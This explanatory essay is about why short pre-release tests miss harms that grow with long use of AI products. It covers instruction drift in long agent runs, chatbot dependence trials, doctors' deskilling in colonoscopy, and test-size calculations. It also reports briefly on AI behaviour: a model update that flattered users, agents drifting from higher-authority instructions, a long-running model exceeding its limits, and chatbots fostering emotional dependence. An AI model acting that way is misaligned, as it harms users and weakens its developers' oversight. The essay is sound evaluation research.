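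This matters for any product that keeps its conversation history when the model changes. A new version of the homework assistant could behave perfectly on a new account and still copy the overly easy exercises from a pupil's old conversations. Developers should therefore test each new version on conversations that older versions produced.

A quick test may not be a good substitute for a long one. Menon and colleagues gave the agents two contradictory instructions to see whether they would follow the one with higher authority. Qwen3-235B did better on this quick test than every model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it drifted in several of the longer tests. Models that resisted drift better did much worse on the quick test. However, the researchers ran each trading experiment only ten times per model, and results often varied between runs.

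### Four weeks with a chatbot

All these tests can run without a real user, so they can't show how people change. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

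At the end of the study, people who had used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more emotionally and had more problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used it, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to the chatbot more.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence of cause, and their results are less alarming. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice were less dependent than people who used text, though voice's advantages faded with heavier daily use. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose any topic. Across all groups, people ended the study slightly less lonely but also socialising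 slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers can't rule out that holidays or the season caused these overall changes.

The trial lasted four weeks, but people used the chatbot for an average of only 5.32 minutes a day. That is about two and a half hours in total, roughly the length of one red-teaming session. Spreading that use over a month gives habits time to form, but the trial is weak evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any earlier change.

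An average can also hide a few serious cases. Dependence averaged 1.45 out of 5 at that first measurement. If 3% of people had gone from that score to a 4 and nobody else had changed, the average would have risen by less than 0.08.

Researchers had already identified emotional dependence as a risk. The paper, which had four authors from OpenAI, appeared a month before the company released the flattering update without a launch test for emotional reliance.

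Later findings are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. This trial did have a group without a chatbot, and it found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), however, links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being.

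These findings needn't conflict. Three weeks may be too short for the harm to develop, or people who choose to keep an AI companion for a long time may differ from people who receive one in an experiment. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a much longer randomized trial.

### Doctors who work without the AI again

Losing a skill through reliance on AI is closer to the homework example, and it can be measured in doctors who perform colonoscopies. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot polyps. The centres then used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

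The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The patients in the second period were slightly younger, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found lower detection after exposure to AI, but the two groups could have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes that Budzyń and colleagues don't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

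Several guidelines and reviews had already warned that AI could erode doctors' skills in this way. But Budzyń and colleagues searched the research up to November 2024 and found no original study that had tested this in colonoscopy. They told The Hospitalist that they had expected a smaller effect than they found.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills only in this Polish study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same effect in a newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use, and measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

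| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone | Adjusted or estimated odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

An odds ratio below 1 means doctors found polyps less often after using AI than before. Neither change was statistically significant. But the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland, so the trial doesn't rule out a meaningful loss of skill.

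The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If skills fade during AI use but return with practice, the Norwegian doctors could have recovered during the last phase, and an average over that phase would hide a brief dip. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have cancelled out a loss. A study of pupils could check for fading and recovery by testing them without the assistant while they still use it, and again at intervals after they stop.

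### Why a clean short test can be almost worthless

How much a short test can reveal depends on whether the risk is the same every day or grows with use. Take an invented product that has harmed 63% of its users by day 90. The share harmed by day t is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/90)^k)

This is a Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe when parts fail. With a scale of 90 days, 63% of users have come to harm by day 90. The shape, k, sets how the risk changes over time. If k is 1, users who have not yet come to harm face the same risk every day. If k is 3, their daily risk grows with the square of the time they have used the product, so doubling that time quadruples the risk.

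On day one, the product with constant risk harms 1 − exp(−1/90), or about 1.1%, of its users. The product with rising risk harms 1 − exp(−(1/90)³), or about 0.00014%, which is roughly 8,000 times fewer. By day 90, the two products have harmed the same number of people.

The next table also gives the number of testers needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The chance that none of the n testers is harmed is exp(−n(t/90)^k). Setting this to 5% gives n = 3.0 × (90/t)^k.

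| Length of test | Harmed, constant risk | Testers needed | Harmed, rising risk | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.1% | 270 | 0.00014% | 2.2 million |
| 7 days | 7.5% | 39 | 0.047% | 6,400 |
| 14 days | 14% | 20 | 0.38% | 800 |
| 28 days | 27% | 10 | 3.0% | 100 |
| 90 days | 63% | 3 | 63% | 3 |

When the risk of failure stays constant over time, a company can make up for a short test by hiring more testers. It learns about as much from 270 people in one day as from ten people in four weeks. But if the risk rises over time, this quickly becomes impractical, and a one-day test would need 2.2 million people to match 100 people testing for four weeks.

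If the product has the constant risk and 1,000 people try it for one day, the chance that none of them comes to harm is about 1 in 67,000. A developer who saw no harm in such a test could therefore safely rule out the constant risk. If the product has the rising risk, the chance is 99.86%. A developer who had thought the product equally likely to be harmless or to have the rising risk should therefore lower her estimate of the danger only from 50% to 49.97%.

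The shape of 3 is an assumption. With a shape of 2, a one-day test would need about 24,000 people instead of 2.2 million. Nobody knows the right shape for pupils who stop practising, and a test too short to produce any cases can't show when they occur. To estimate the shape, researchers would have to follow people long enough to see some of them come to harm, and record when it happened.

The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every case and that the harm never happens without the product, but some pupils stop practising anyway. If 10% would stop within 28 days without the assistant, and the assistant makes 3% of the rest stop, researchers would have to distinguish a stopping rate of 10% from one of about 12.7%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, they would need about 2,200 pupils with the assistant and 2,200 without it, compared with the 100 in the table.

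### Four ways to look for slow failures

The fastest way to run a longer test is to simulate conversations, with a program playing the user. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, tests whether a chatbot encourages simulated users to withdraw from other people and become almost totally dependent on it. *CoMPASS* describes these behaviours as "extreme by design". That makes a bad response easy to recognise, but a chatbot that passes could still encourage a much milder dependence in many more people.

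The simulated user also changes only in ways the designer chose, so simulation is best for finding failures in the assistant's own behaviour.

Trials with real users can show changes in people, including unpredicted ones if the researchers measure enough outcomes. Their main drawback is that they are slow. The Polish study's paper came out in August 2025, more than three years after its last colonoscopy in March 2022. AI developers replace their models much faster. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a study lasting two school terms would probably span two or three versions.

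Researchers could ask the developer to keep one version unchanged for the trial, but the results might then be about a product that nobody else still uses. Or they could allow updates, start a new class on the assistant every month, and compare pupils who have used it for the same length of time but started with different versions. That would need more schools, and classes that start in different months may also differ in other ways.

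Staged release avoids some of these delays. The company gives a small group access, monitors what happens, and expands access if all goes well. Large numbers of users can partly make up for short stages. If 100,000 people use the product with the rising risk for two weeks, about 375 of them will come to harm. That is plenty to detect if the company measures the right thing, but a company that monitored only ratings and complaints could miss all of them. The A/B test of GPT-4o involved real users, but it mainly measured whether they liked the model.

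Staged release also means some people come to harm before the company finds the problem, and the first users may not be typical. OpenAI's staff could notice when a long-running model exceeded its limits because they knew what it was supposed to be doing, but they would be much less likely to notice a 14-year-old gradually losing a skill.

Finally, developers can give every new version the same tests. This takes little effort and works well for detecting gradual changes in the model, such as praise that becomes warmer with each update. But if an AI model grades the replies, the developer has to keep that grader unchanged too, or a shift in its standards could hide changes in the model being tested. Repeated tests also can't show how the switch to a new version affects people, who may be upset by it even if both versions pass every test. *CoMPASS* cites an analysis of an online community for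 people with AI partners, which found that some grieved when a new version replaced the old one.

The methods suit different causes in the homework example, and each has its own way of missing them.

| Cause | Most suitable method | What could still hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Hints turn into full answers in a long conversation | Simulated conversation of at least two hours | The simulated pupil asks more varied questions than a tired real one |
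| The assistant's memory keeps exercises too easy | Simulated account with six weeks of history | The made-up mistakes don't resemble a pupil's real ones |
| Updates make praise for weak work warmer | The same essays for every version, with the first version as the baseline | The grader changes too |
| Pupils stop trying before they ask | Trial with a comparison group and tests without the assistant | The trial ends after four weeks |
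| Teachers read fewer essays | Staged release to a few schools for two terms, with a count of essays read | Teachers read more because they know that someone is counting |

A developer could start all of these before a full release, but the last two would still be running months later. It would have to delay the release or go ahead without their results. If it goes ahead, it should decide in advance which results would make it change or withdraw the product, because by the time the results arrive, many schools will depend on the assistant and withdrawing it will be much harder.
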